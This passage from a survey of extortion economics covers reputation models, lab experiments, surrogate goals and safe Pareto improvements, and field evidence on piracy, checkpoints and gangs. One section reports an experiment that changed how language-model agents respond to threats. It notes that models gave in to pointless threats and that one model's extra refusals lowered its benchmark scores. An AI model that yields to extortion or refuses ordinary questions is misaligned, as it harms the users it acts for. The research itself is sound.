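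They apply the model to a corrupt judge who demands bribes from defendants and passes harsher sentences than they deserve on those who refuse. Suppose a harsher sentence costs a defendant 10 and costs an ordinary judge 2, because it may lead to an investigation. Defendants think there is a 5 per cent chance that the judge is tough, and one in ten of them refuses to pay in any circumstances. If the judge has three defendants left and the earlier ones pay, the formulas in the paper give these results:

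| | Most the defendant will pay | Chance that the judge punishes a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| First defendant | 10 | 100% |
| Second defendant | 2.25 | 22.5% |
| Third defendant | 0.50 | 5% |

Only a tough judge would punish the last defendant, because an ordinary judge has no reason to. If the second defendant refuses, an ordinary judge sometimes punishes him. After seeing that punishment, the third defendant thinks there is a 22 per cent chance that the judge is tough, and will pay up to 2.22. Nine defendants in ten are willing to pay, so the judge expects to get back exactly the 2 that the punishment cost him. If the first defendant refuses, two defendants are still to come and the reputation is worth more than 2, so an ordinary judge always punishes. The first defendant is therefore willing to pay the full 10, even though he thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the judge is tough.

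In earlier models of reputation, which did not allow payments, a very small suspicion was useful only in a long game. Here it is always useful, because even a slight fear of punishment makes a victim willing to pay a little. The one defendant in ten who won't pay receives the harsher sentence. Punishing him is pure waste for everyone in the courtroom, but it keeps other defendants willing to pay bribes.

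The example comes from a real dispute over Thomas Maloney, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, who took bribes from some defendants. William Bracy and Roger Collins, who had not paid him, were convicted of murder in his court and sentenced to death. They asked for a new trial, arguing that his corruption in other cases had given him a reason to be biased against them. The legal scholar Ian Ayres agreed that a judge in Maloney's position would want a reputation for harshness towards those who didn't pay. Richard Posner, one of the appeal judges, replied that an incentive to favour the prosecution didn't mean Maloney had favoured it more than he would have anyway. He also warned that a rule of automatic retrial could undo tens of thousands of judgments, since Maloney alone had presided over some 6,000 cases.

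The model by Dal Bó and colleagues shows that the incentive can exist even for a judge with few cases left. They claim that it settles the debate in Ayres's favour, but it can't show that Maloney acted on the incentive in any particular trial, which was Posner's point. Ayres also suggested that a judge may give harsh sentences to divert the attention of prosecutors and voters from the bribes. A judge with that motive would be harsh even if no future defendant ever heard about it. The incentive seems a good reason to re-examine such trials, but it doesn't remove the need to examine each one.

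### How news spreads a threat

The judge's later defendants hear about every earlier case, but most extortionists can't count on their victims hearing about earlier punishments. In the simulation in *The Extortion Relationship*, a gang that spent 300 on each punishment roughly broke even when shopkeepers learned only from their own experience. Punishing a shopkeeper made him obedient for about 100 steps, long enough for three or four payments of 100.

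When shopkeepers relied on their own memories, a cost of 1,000 ruined the gangs. At the same cost, a gang could begin to overcome resistance once news of a punishment travelled at least three squares on the simulation's 33-by-33 grid. When news travelled only one or two squares, nobody paid. A newspaper report of a fire may therefore help a gang more than the fire itself.

When news of a fire spread widely, it also had a drawback for the gang. If all the shopkeepers had heard of the same fire, they forgot it at the same rate and began refusing at the same moment. When punishing was easy for the gang, one more fire was enough to restore obedience.

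A reputation can also benefit people who did nothing to earn it. Some of the extortionists in the simulation were fakers, who demanded money but never punished anyone. After 1,000 steps, the fakers were on average between 1.2 and about 100 times as rich as the real mafiosi, depending on the settings, because they collected payments without paying for punishments. A real gang therefore has a reason to attack its imitators, which is a further harm caused by extortion.

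The simulation builds on a model by Alastair Smith and Federico Varese, in which violence is a sign that the mafia has incomplete control. Shopkeepers refuse to pay when they think that the police are strong or that the person demanding money is only pretending to be from the mafia. Once a gang has driven out the impostors and the police are weak, everyone pays, so there is no violence. Violence returns after a shock, such as a change in policing or in the size of the demands. If this is right, the streets worst affected by extortion may have no arson.

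### Victims with reputations of their own

Others may be watching Ruth too. Refusing a committed Sam leaves her 9 worse off than paying. Each later extortionist her refusal deters spares her a loss of 2, so refusing is worthwhile if she expects to deter at least five. Baumann writes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that giving in encourages other people to extort you, which he considers the strongest signalling effect on the victim's side. He thinks it may explain why so many people feel strongly that one should never give in.

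A government that refuses to negotiate with hijackers faces many possible extortionists, each of whom faces only one government. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* concludes that this reverses the incentives. The government has good reason to resist even if resisting leads to great harm, whereas a hijacker has no other victims to impress. But this holds only if hijackers think of themselves as separate. A movement that plans to take hostages from several countries, or from the same country for many years, has future victims to impress.

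The outcome is hardest to predict when both sides have many future opponents. Sam needs to influence four later victims to justify using the device, and Ruth needs to deter five later extortionists to justify enduring it. If both expect to meet ten, each has good reason not to back down, and they may lose a total of 18 in a dispute over 2. As with any precommitment, a victim's reputation helps only if extortionists know of it in time.

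It is also uncertain whether extortionists gain from being known to carry out their threats. Baumann says that ruthlessness earns respect in a mafia, or for a school bully, and makes future threats more credible. But he guesses that the overall effect on a threatener's reputation is bad in most cases, though he calls this far from clear. People may avoid the threatener or combine against him. The models above leave this out because their victims can't move away or organise.

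### Rare threats and large losses

Even if extortionists seldom carry out refused threats, the harm may be large compared with the gains from bargaining. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes this argument about the distant future, in which groups with different moral views might control vast resources. Trade between them could be very valuable. For instance, if a group that wants ordinary flourishing human societies took our galaxy and a group that wants as much happiness as possible took all the others, each would get nearly everything it wanted.

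The same differences in values create opportunities for extortion. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources, and the more he cares, the more she can demand. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

According to the essay, advanced AI will probably make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help trade by removing the need for trust. Such contracts would presumably help Alice too, since they could bind her to carry out a threat as well as to keep a promise. A legal system to prevent such threats might not be stable or acceptable to all sides, according to the essay.

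How much harm executed threats would do depends on how one weighs bad things against good ones. Suppose all the world's resources could produce 100 units of value by Bob's standards, and that he would achieve 10 without trade and 60 with it. Suppose also that other groups use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats against what he values. If those resources can do only as much harm as they could have done good, he loses 1 unit, and trade is still well worthwhile. If they can do 50 times as much harm, he loses 50, which is his entire gain from trade. If they can do more than 60 times as much, the world is worse than nothing by his standards.

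Forethought gives several reasons why bad things could matter so much. Someone may believe that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. As an empirical matter, it may also take fewer resources to produce something terrible than something equally good.

Alternatively, value may be bounded above, meaning that there is a limit to how good the world can become. Whether good things can make up for executed threats then depends on how one adds up good and bad. If the limit applies to their combined total, a rich civilisation can make up for some executed threats by producing more good things, as long as bad things don't weigh much more heavily. If one adds them up separately, nothing can offset the bad once the good has reached its limit. If the bad also has a limit, at least as far from zero as the limit on the good, a very large civilisation would probably reach both, and the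 total would be zero at best.

If two groups see no upper limit on value and each wants as much as possible of its own preferred thing, they have little to offer each other. There may then be few gains from trade for threats to destroy. Executed threats would still do damage, but preventing them wouldn't be enough to bring about a very good future by either group's standards.

The argument therefore holds only if executed threats use up a meaningful share of resources and bad things either weigh heavily or count separately. Forethought discusses the second condition at length but offers no estimate for the first, and says that it hasn't studied threats in depth. Its essay adds that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because people fear that discussing threats could make them more common. The models of reputation and commitment don't provide an estimate either, because their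 rates of executed threats depend on assumed numbers. In the example with Sam and Ruth, the rate was one project in 80 when both judged the odds correctly, and every project when both underestimated them.

Even without an estimate, Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, and giving up a lot to do so if necessary. Paying extortionists would stop them from carrying out threats, but it would encourage more people to make them. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) proposes giving an agent an added goal, so that threats are aimed at something its principal doesn't mind losing. This would reduce the harm without requiring anyone to stop making threats. People who refuse on moral grounds to threaten others could also lose most of their resources to people without such scruples, even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

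## Experiments with people and with language models

The models of executed threats rely on assumptions about how stubborn, vengeful or committed the players are. Experimenters can observe how people behave when they play such games for money, although the sums are usually small.

### Punishing a refusal

Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter (2011), in *Extortion in the laboratory*, tested whether people carry out threats after a refusal. An extortionist and a victim play a game of 15 rounds. In each round the extortionist demands a cash payment, the victim pays or refuses, and the extortionist may punish a refusal. Both players know the payoffs and when the game will end.

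If both players care only about their own money, the extortionist won't punish the victim in the last round, because doing so can't bring her any more payments. The victim can therefore safely refuse. Since he will refuse in the last round whatever happened earlier, she gains nothing by punishing him in the fourteenth round either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In equilibrium the victim refuses every demand and the extortionist never punishes him.

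The subjects did nearly the opposite. Most victims paid, and extortionists punished more often and more severely as they gained experience.

Bolle and colleagues found this behaviour compatible with linear spite, meaning the extortionist values each dollar the victim loses at a fixed fraction of a dollar. Suppose punishment costs her $1 for every $5 it takes from him, and she values his losses at 25 cents in the dollar. Taking $5 from him is then worth $1.25 to her, so she will do it even in the last round. A victim who knows this is better off paying any demand smaller than the punishment.

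Reputation might also explain the punishments, since a selfish extortionist can profit by imitating a spiteful one. But if she punishes for the sake of reputation, she should punish less as the end approaches, as the corrupt judge did with his last defendants. Spite better explains punishment that increases with experience, though some extortionists may also have learned that punishing works.

If spite explains these punishments, they are less clearly executed threats in the strict sense, which leave the extortionist worse off. A spiteful extortionist may enjoy punishing the victim enough to come out ahead, and so may resemble someone who wanted to hurt the victim anyway. In this game, spite can't be told apart from anger at being refused, because the extortionist could punish only after a refusal. Letting her also take money from victims who had paid would have shown whether the refusal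 mattered.

### Choosing to live off producers

The extortionists in that game had the power to punish from the start. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, let people choose between producing and preying on those who produce. In each of three sessions at the University of Pittsburgh, ten students made this choice again in each of 30 rounds. Predators spent all their time on predation, while producers divided theirs between production and defence. The instructions avoided these words and referred only to "Type A" and "Type B" players.

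Producers as a group keep a fraction 1/(1 + θR/D) of what they make, where R is the number of predators per producer, D is the time producers spend on defence divided by the time they spend producing, and θ is the effectiveness of predation. Duffy and Kim set θ at 3.4, which strongly favours predators. In equilibrium, seven of the ten players are predators. The three producers spend 70 per cent of their time on defence but keep only 23 per cent of their output.

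Three more sessions had an eleventh player, the "government agent", who earned the same as a producer. Before the others chose, the agent publicly set how much time every producer had to spend on defence, and couldn't change it afterwards.

| | Predators | Producers' time spent on defence | Players' time spent producing | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone produces and nobody defends | 0 of 10 | 0% | 100% | $6.00 each |
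| Equilibrium without a government | 7 of 10 | 70% | 9% | $0.60 for predators, $0.41 for producers |
| Equilibrium with a government | 0 of 10 | 80% | 20% | $1.20 each |

The first row is not an equilibrium, because anyone could gain by turning predator.

Without a government, the subjects came fairly close to the predicted outcome. In the last ten rounds, slightly more than seven of the ten players on average chose predation, and producers spent 56 per cent of their time on defence. Most of the shortfall from the predicted level of defence came from one session, where the average was 29 per cent. In two rounds of that session all ten players chose predation, so there was nothing to steal. Most players responded sensibly to what they expected from the others, but they had trouble predicting what the others would do, and few stayed predators or producers throughout.

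In the last ten rounds with a government, producers spent 79 per cent of their time on defence, and an average of only 0.57 of the ten players chose predation. The agents took about ten rounds to discover that 80 per cent on defence was enough. Each of them later tried 70 per cent again at least once, hoping that everyone would go on producing, with little success. Average earnings for a session of about 75 minutes were $34.95, compared with $28.60 without a government.

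These results support the prediction that people turn to predation when it is profitable. They also show how much the timing of defence matters. The two equilibria differ by only ten percentage points of defence, but one has seven predators and the other has none. A producer deciding alone takes the number of predators as given, whereas the agent could discourage predation by committing everyone to defence first, as Ruth did when she bought her shield before Sam bought his device. Even so, people in the town with a government would spend four fifths of their time on defence, despite having no predators.

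Other experiments had similar results. *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (Anderton, 1997) tested a model that predicts no predation, then full predation, then partial predation as attack becomes more effective. Over eight decision periods, players' choices moved clearly towards the predictions, mostly in the first few periods. Duffy and Kim also describe a 1998 experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, in which pairs of players divided their resources between producing and fighting over the output. Players produced less when the rules made fighting more effective.

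However, people may not be able to create a useful government themselves. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012), participants could use their resources to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Letting them form groups and pool their resources did not lead to more cooperation. One likely reason is that a group can also pool its resources for plunder, whereas Duffy and Kim's agent could only order people to defend themselves.

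The predators in these experiments took a share of the output without making a demand, so the producers had nothing to refuse, and this was not extortion in the full sense. The experiments are evidence about why people take up appropriation and defence, but not about carrying out threats.

### Giving an agent something else to lose

If extortionists punish refusals, as they did in the laboratory, victims could try to make the punishment harmless. Surrogate goals are a proposed way to do this. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016, while he was at CLR, and Baumann later named it.

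In an example from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. So she makes herself strongly want no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across to exist. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she is still alive. People can't easily change what they care about, so Baumann mainly has in mind AI systems that act for someone else.

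The new goal shouldn't affect Alice's behaviour when nobody is threatening her, which is why he chose such an unlikely object. The goal should also be unrelated to what she already cares about. If her surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could use a single death threat to target both that goal and something she already cares about.

The surrogate threat should also have the same downsides for the extortionist as the original one, and be as likely to succeed. If it is more attractive, for example because making spheres is legal and murder isn't, Alice will receive more threats. If it is less attractive, Bob may punish her for adopting the goal, and he would aim that punishment at her life. Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", leaving threats exactly as attractive as before. This is hard to arrange, because the price of platinum may change and the downsides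 differ between extortionists. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides will seldom know exactly how attractive each threat is.

Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. If he thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life as before, and she will be no worse off than without the surrogate goal. But once she has adopted the goal, she has a reason to keep quiet about it, because anyone who learns of it can use it against her, so it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. An extortionist who could inspect or simulate an AI system might be able to check its goals himself.

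### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of what *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls a safe Pareto improvement. Suppose several parties each appoint a representative to play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as before, and the parties can be certain of this without knowing how the representatives would otherwise have played.

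Their main example has two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert by sending its army. If both send armies, the countries fight a war. The countries can instead jointly tell their commissions to raise no army and send only their leaders, but to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

| | Payoffs under the original instructions | Payoffs under the new instructions |
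|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions still act as though the first row were −3 for each side, so they should make the same demands as before. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and both do so one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Neither country is worse off under the new instructions, however the commissions play.

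The result assumes that representatives never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does. It also assumes that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because a commissioner who knows that no war can follow might well become bolder. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest tying the commissioners' pay to the payoffs in their instructions, which would give them a reason to fear the clash.

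Later work applies the idea to other kinds of agreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses renegotiation, in which programs that bargain for their owners first play as they would have anyway, then replace the result with a better one if it is inefficient. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players commit in advance to actions that depend on which meaningless tokens they choose.

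In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add the option for players to burn money or pay each other. In one example, two players in a game of Chicken would get −9 each if neither swerved. With tokens and payments, they instead crash five times in 12 and both swerve the rest of the time, which gives them −2 each on average. Every other outcome is at least as good for both players as before. In randomly generated games, such payments made safe improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did.

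### Why the reward for arming remains

Baumann says that a surrogate goal doesn't prevent the loss of resources to extortion. Suppose Ruth sends an agent to bargain with Sam, and the agent treats Sam burning 2 of his own money exactly as it would treat him using the device. If the agent gives in, Sam gets 7 and Ruth gets 3, as before. If it refuses and Sam burns the money, he ends up with −2, also as before, but Ruth gets 0 instead of −6. Together they are then 12 worse off than if they had agreed, compared with 18 when Sam used the device.

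Sam's gain from extortion is the same in every case, so he has just as much reason to acquire the power to threaten. At a price of 1.5 for the device, he still gains 0.5 by buying it. Ruth's shield is still worth 2 to her, because her agent concedes as much as she would have without the surrogate goal.

Sam still has to buy the device, even though he won't use it if Ruth refuses. Anyone can burn money, so if the agent gave in to everyone with 2 to burn, people who could never have hurt Ruth would start threatening her. To keep threats no more attractive than before, the agent has to respond only to people who could have carried out the harmful threat.

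### Threatening a language model with burned money

A surrogate goal works only if the agent reacts to the harmless threat as it would to the harmful one. In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, which they believed was the first experimental work on whether agents can be made to react this way. The agents were language models with the surrogate goal of preventing an extortionist from burning his own money.

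The experimenters wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and checked them by hand. In one, a fraudulent firm demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its directory. The firm's harmful threat is to spend a certain sum spreading rumours about the restaurant, and its surrogate threat is to burn the same sum. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore. The experimenters asked the model 20 times per scenario whether the victim should give in, to estimate how often it would advise giving in.

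The models were OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-4-1106-preview, released in November 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. All were at least two years old when the paper appeared, and much more capable models have since replaced them, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

Some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial because they would have treated all threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore instructed the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. The results show whether a model can apply a given pattern of responses to a new threat, but they are little evidence of how models respond to extortion without such instructions.

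The experiment compared four methods:

- A plain prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer a surrogate threat as it had answered the harmful one.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as a harmful one, and then asked for its response to the rewritten text.
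- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

The three steps take place in separate conversations, so the model that gives the final response isn't shown that the original threat was to burn money. If it were, it might refuse more often on the grounds that the user would suffer no real harm. The same worry applies to the bolder commissioner.

Oesterheld and colleagues measured the error by comparing how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat after the change with how often it had originally given in to the harmful one. They squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the squares, so an error of 0.001 would correspond to a difference of about 3 percentage points. They also subtracted the error expected from chance, which matters with so few answers. Two sets of 20 answers from a model with a fixed 40 per cent probability of giving in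 would typically differ by about 15 percentage points. The subtraction can make an estimated error negative.

Fine-tuning had the smallest error, the three-step procedure had a slightly larger one, and the plain prompt had a much larger one. The ranking held across the models, but only GPT-3.5 could be fine-tuned, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Training it on its own earlier answers worked better than training it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

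The methods differed more clearly in their side effects. An agent that cares about burning money might waste its owner's resources on preventing fires that have nothing to do with extortion. The experimenters therefore wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was using this as a threat. The approximate changes in the models' behaviour were as follows:

| Method | Change in the probability of acting to save the money |
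|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Plain prompt, with the model reasoning in writing first | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning combined with the plain prompt | About 9 points |
| Plain prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

The three-step procedure did well here because it leaves any text without a surrogate threat as it is. Both this procedure and fine-tuning also left responses to harmful threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 showed no large drop on such tests, but Claude 3 Opus scored much lower, apparently because it refused more questions.

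Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall, and the evidence supports them for simple choices between giving in and refusing. It is less clear what the agent should do when it has other options. For example, the restaurant owner might be able to answer the rumours with advertisements, but there is no obvious equivalent response to burning money.

### What a laboratory leaves out

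Nobody in the language-model experiment played the extortionist. The scenarios gave both threats the same stated cost, and the experimenters chose which one the model would face. A real extortionist would make that choice himself, and would have to believe that the agent cared about burned money before threatening to burn it. Even then, he would have no particular reason to choose this harmless threat if the agent responded equally to both. The agent's owner could give him one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats, but this would put her at greater risk from an extortionist who hadn't heard of the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

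The model loses nothing if it misjudges a threat, and the written scenarios also give it information that victims usually lack, such as what the extortionist would lose by carrying out the threat. A shopkeeper threatened with arson, for example, has to guess whether the gang is able to burn down the shop.

The main difficulty with human subjects is that the stakes are small. Someone whose threat has just been refused may spend a dollar to punish the other player, but might not risk years in prison for the same satisfaction. Victims may also refuse more readily when they have little to lose. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate how often people punish refusals, how often victims refuse, or both.

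The experiments also provide little evidence about people buying the means to do harm, because the experimenters supplied those means. Bolle and colleagues gave one player the power to punish, and Duffy and Kim's predators gave up only what they would have earned as producers. A more direct test would offer Sam's device for sale before he and Ruth bargain, and vary both the harm it does and the size of their project. If Nash's model is right, only the harm should affect how much subjects will pay for the device.

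## Field evidence from protection rackets, piracy and weapons programmes

Pirates and gangs have to find their own boats, guns and recruits, unlike the subjects of laboratory experiments. Field data may therefore show whether people acquire the power to threaten because others will pay them not to use it. They can also show how much is wasted compared with what victims pay, and the evidence on this is much better.

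### What Somali piracy cost

Somali pirates captured ships and held them for ransom. In *The Welfare Cost of Lawlessness* (2012), Besley, Fetzer and Mueller used what merchants paid to hire ships to estimate the damage. In the published version (2014), they conclude that the increase in attacks in 2008 raised shipping costs on the exposed routes by about 8 to 12 per cent, and that pirates' revenue of around $120 million came with a welfare loss of more than $630 million.

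According to the 2012 draft, Besley and colleagues matched records of pirate attacks to about 24,000 contracts for dry bulk ships, which carry goods such as grain and iron ore. The customer pays a daily rate, which normally covers the owner's extra spending on insurance and guards. They counted a contract as exposed to piracy if the shortest sea route between its two ports crossed a large rectangle of ocean off Somalia.

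Attacks in that area rose from 2.8 a month before May 2008 to 17.1 a month afterwards. Exposed routes cost about the same as others before that date but more afterwards, even though rates everywhere fell sharply in the financial crisis. Each extra attack per month added a little under 0.6 per cent to the daily rate, so 14.3 extra attacks added about 8 per cent. The 12 per cent estimate is based on the date on which insurers declared the area a war risk, instead of the number of attacks.

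The weather provides another check, because pirates attack from small open boats that are hard to use in strong winds. In July and August attacks fell back to their earlier level, while March and April had more than 30 each. After 2008, hiring a ship through the Gulf of Aden cost about 14 per cent less in the windy months than in the calm ones. This pattern didn't exist before then, and it is hard to think of anything except piracy that would have produced it.

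To get from shipping rates to waste, the draft multiplies the increase by the traffic through the Gulf of Aden in 2010, which gives an extra cost of $758 million. Ransoms came to about $200 million, of which the pirates kept about $120 million after expenses. The extra cost divides as follows:

| | Amount | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pirates' profit | $120 million | Transfer |
| Pirates' expenses | $80 million | Waste |
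| Remaining cost to shipping, including guards, delay and damage | $558 million | Waste |

Each dollar of profit therefore came with more than five dollars of waste, and about seven times as much of this waste came from the victims' side as from the pirates' operations. A tax of 0.8 per cent on ship hire would have raised the same $120 million, which shows how inefficient extortion was as a way of moving money to pirates.

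These figures depend on the assumption that all cargo ships faced the same increase as dry bulk ships. If piracy had no effect on container ships, the affected tonnage would fall from 646 million to 279 million, and the waste to roughly $210 million, which is still more than the pirates' profit. Including routes through the wider Somali area and costs that shipowners don't pass on raised the draft's range to between $0.9 billion and $3.3 billion.

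The World (2017) reported a much higher accounting estimate of $6.6 billion to $6.9 billion for 2011. Besley and colleagues criticise earlier accounting estimates for not comparing the outcome with what would have happened without piracy. Naval patrols are especially hard to account for because a navy has to crew and pay for its ships whether or not they are chasing pirates, as an article published by the International Growth Centre points out.

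### Guards, and what brought the pirates out

A team of four guards to defend a ship against pirates cost about $3,000 a day, and when Besley and colleagues drafted their paper, pirates had never hijacked a ship carrying such a team. They calculate that putting a team on every ship using the Suez Canal would have cost between $302 million and $486 million in 2010, less than their lowest estimate of what piracy cost this traffic. If these estimates are right, the industry was buying too few guards.

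Like the shopkeepers' shutters, guards on one ship could divert pirates to others, though guards on every ship might have left them with no easy target. According to The World, half the ships in the area carried guards by the end of 2011, up from a quarter at the start of the year, and only about one attack in ten ended in a hijacking. But the average ransom had risen to $5 million, so an attack could still be worth attempting.

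The World Bank (2013) warned that such measures work only while they remain in force, and may cost too much to keep up. It recommended a political settlement with the local powerholders who let pirates operate from the shore. If that succeeded, the industry could stop paying for guards, who otherwise have to stay on the ships even when there are no attacks, because their presence deters them.

We can't tell from the shipping data why people became pirates. According to the draft, piracy surged mainly because of events on land, where the government of Puntland, a region of Somalia, had run out of money to pay its police. Pirates had also long posed as coastguards protecting Somali waters from illegal fishing. Some may therefore have had boats and guns before ransoms became a business, and the collapse of policing made these easier to use.

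The draft includes a simple model in which people become pirates if the expected profit exceeds the cost of starting, but it doesn't estimate how many more would start if ransoms rose by, say, a tenth. The seasonal pattern shows that attacks respond to the cost of attacking. It doesn't show how many people become pirates in the first place, since those who stay ashore in July still have their boats.

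How pirates used captured ships is better evidence of their motive. They held the first dry bulk ship they hijacked for 41 days and released it for $750,000. Guarding a ship and its crew for that long makes little sense unless the pirates expect a ransom. The men and anchorages needed for this served mainly to make threats, even if the original guns also had other uses.

### Many checkpoints on one road

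The extortionists in Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, were soldiers and police, so they already had weapons. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, Olken and Barron (2009) sent local surveyors to ride with truck drivers on 304 trips between November 2005 and July 2006. The surveyors recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments, which averaged about $40 a trip, or 13 per cent of the trip's cost. The wages of the driver and his assistant made up 10 per cent.

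Drivers whom the researchers only interviewed reported more than twice as much in bribes as surveyors observed while riding along. Drivers received a fixed sum for expenses and kept what they didn't spend, so they had reason to exaggerate the bribes to their employers and to pay as little as possible on the road.

At a typical checkpoint, the driver handed over 55 cents to $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes, and drove on. In 5,387 such transactions, the officer mentioned an offence only 21 times. Drivers who refused risked a beating, a long delay or a ticket that would make them lose days of work. At weigh stations, drivers of overloaded trucks got something in return for paying, since they avoided a fine, but two thirds of the trucks within the weight limit had to pay as well.

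Olken and Barron wanted to know how the number of extortionists affects the price. Suppose drivers would make 100 trips a week on a free road, and one trip fewer for every dollar in total tolls. If each checkpoint sets its own toll to collect as much as it can, the results are as follows:

| Checkpoints | Toll at each | Total toll per trip | Trips per week | Total collected per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
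| 1 | $50 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 3 | $25 | $75 | 25 | $1,875 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 | 20 | $1,600 |
| 9 | $10 | $90 | 10 | $900 |

More checkpoints mean a lower toll at each but a higher total, because an officer who raises his own toll ignores what the others lose when there are fewer trips. A single boss controlling all the checkpoints would keep the total at $50 however many there were.

The example also shows why too many people take up this kind of extortion. When a fourth checkpoint opens, it collects $400 a week, while the other three together lose $675. If a checkpoint costs $300 a week to run, the newcomer makes a profit even though the checkpoints collect less in total than before. A fifth would collect only about $278, so no one opens it. The four spend $1,200 a week to collect $1,600. A boss with a single checkpoint would spend $300 to collect $2,500, and drivers would make more trips.

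The peace agreement that ended a 30-year civil war in Aceh provided the test. The government withdrew more than 31,000 of its roughly 55,000 soldiers and police. On the road from Meulaboh to Medan, the number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 31 to 2.5 per trip. The number stayed at about 12 on the last part of the road, in the neighbouring province of North Sumatra, where the withdrawal didn't apply.

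The officers in North Sumatra raised their prices, and the average payment at each checkpoint there rose by roughly 5 to 8 per cent for each 10 per cent fall in the expected number of checkpoints on the whole trip. If the same relation held over the whole change, removing nearly two thirds of the checkpoints would have reduced a driver's total checkpoint payments by only about a fifth to two fifths.

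This partial response suggests that the officers set prices independently, since under a single boss the remaining checkpoints would have made up the entire loss. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Olken and Barron couldn't rule out a full response in four of the six versions of the checkpoint calculation. They also compared this road with another where fewer checkpoints had closed, and the results were similar, so a general rise in prices is an unlikely explanation.

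Officers near the destination also had more bargaining power, and collected more, than those near the start. If a completed trip is worth $100 and each of two officers can take half of what the driver still stands to gain, the second officer takes $50. The driver therefore stands to gain only $50 when he meets the first officer, who takes $25. Officers also charged more for newer trucks and valuable cargo.

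This study shows how armed officials price their threats once they are able to make them, but not that anyone became a soldier in order to extort money from truck drivers. The army was in Aceh to fight a war, and its checkpoints served security as well as raising money. The power to threaten, acquired for one purpose, can easily be used to extort money. This makes motives harder to infer, because a soldier who collects tolls every day may have only the equipment he would have had anyway.

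### When two gangs stop fighting

An agreement between gangs in El Salvador raised the payments they extorted. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of a large distributor of consumer goods and medicines that delivered throughout the country. Between March 2012 and March 2019, the firm made more than 50,000 payments to gangs. Before entering gang territory, a driver would stop, meet a gang representative and call the firm's security team, which confirmed and recorded the amount. Payments averaged about $8, and the firm paid about $16 a day for each truck that had to pay, or half the daily cost of employing its driver.

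In March 2016 the leaders of MS-13 and Barrio 18, two gangs that had been fighting over territory in El Salvador, announced a pact to respect each other's boundaries, with a committee of 12 to settle disputes. Homicides in the country fell by nearly half. Brown and colleagues compared places where the gangs had competed with places where one gang had committed nearly all the killings, and where the pact should therefore have changed little. Extortion payments in the formerly contested places rose by 20 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and by 35 per cent in more developed areas.

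Extortion rose after the gangs' pact in El Salvador, whereas an agreement among the Aceh checkpoints would have lowered the total toll. The results differ because a truck on the Meulaboh road had to pay every checkpoint in turn, while a truck in El Salvador paid only the gang that controlled the place of delivery. The gangs were fighting over who could collect tolls, and in the model that Brown and colleagues use, fighting and collecting each make the other harder. Once the fighting stopped, each gang could put more effort into extortion. Brown and colleagues also found signs that gangs threatened violence more often after the pact.

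The result also differs from Mehlum and colleagues' model, in which rival gangs raise the price of protection. The Salvadoran gangs mostly had exclusive territories, so the distributor wasn't paying one gang to keep the other away.

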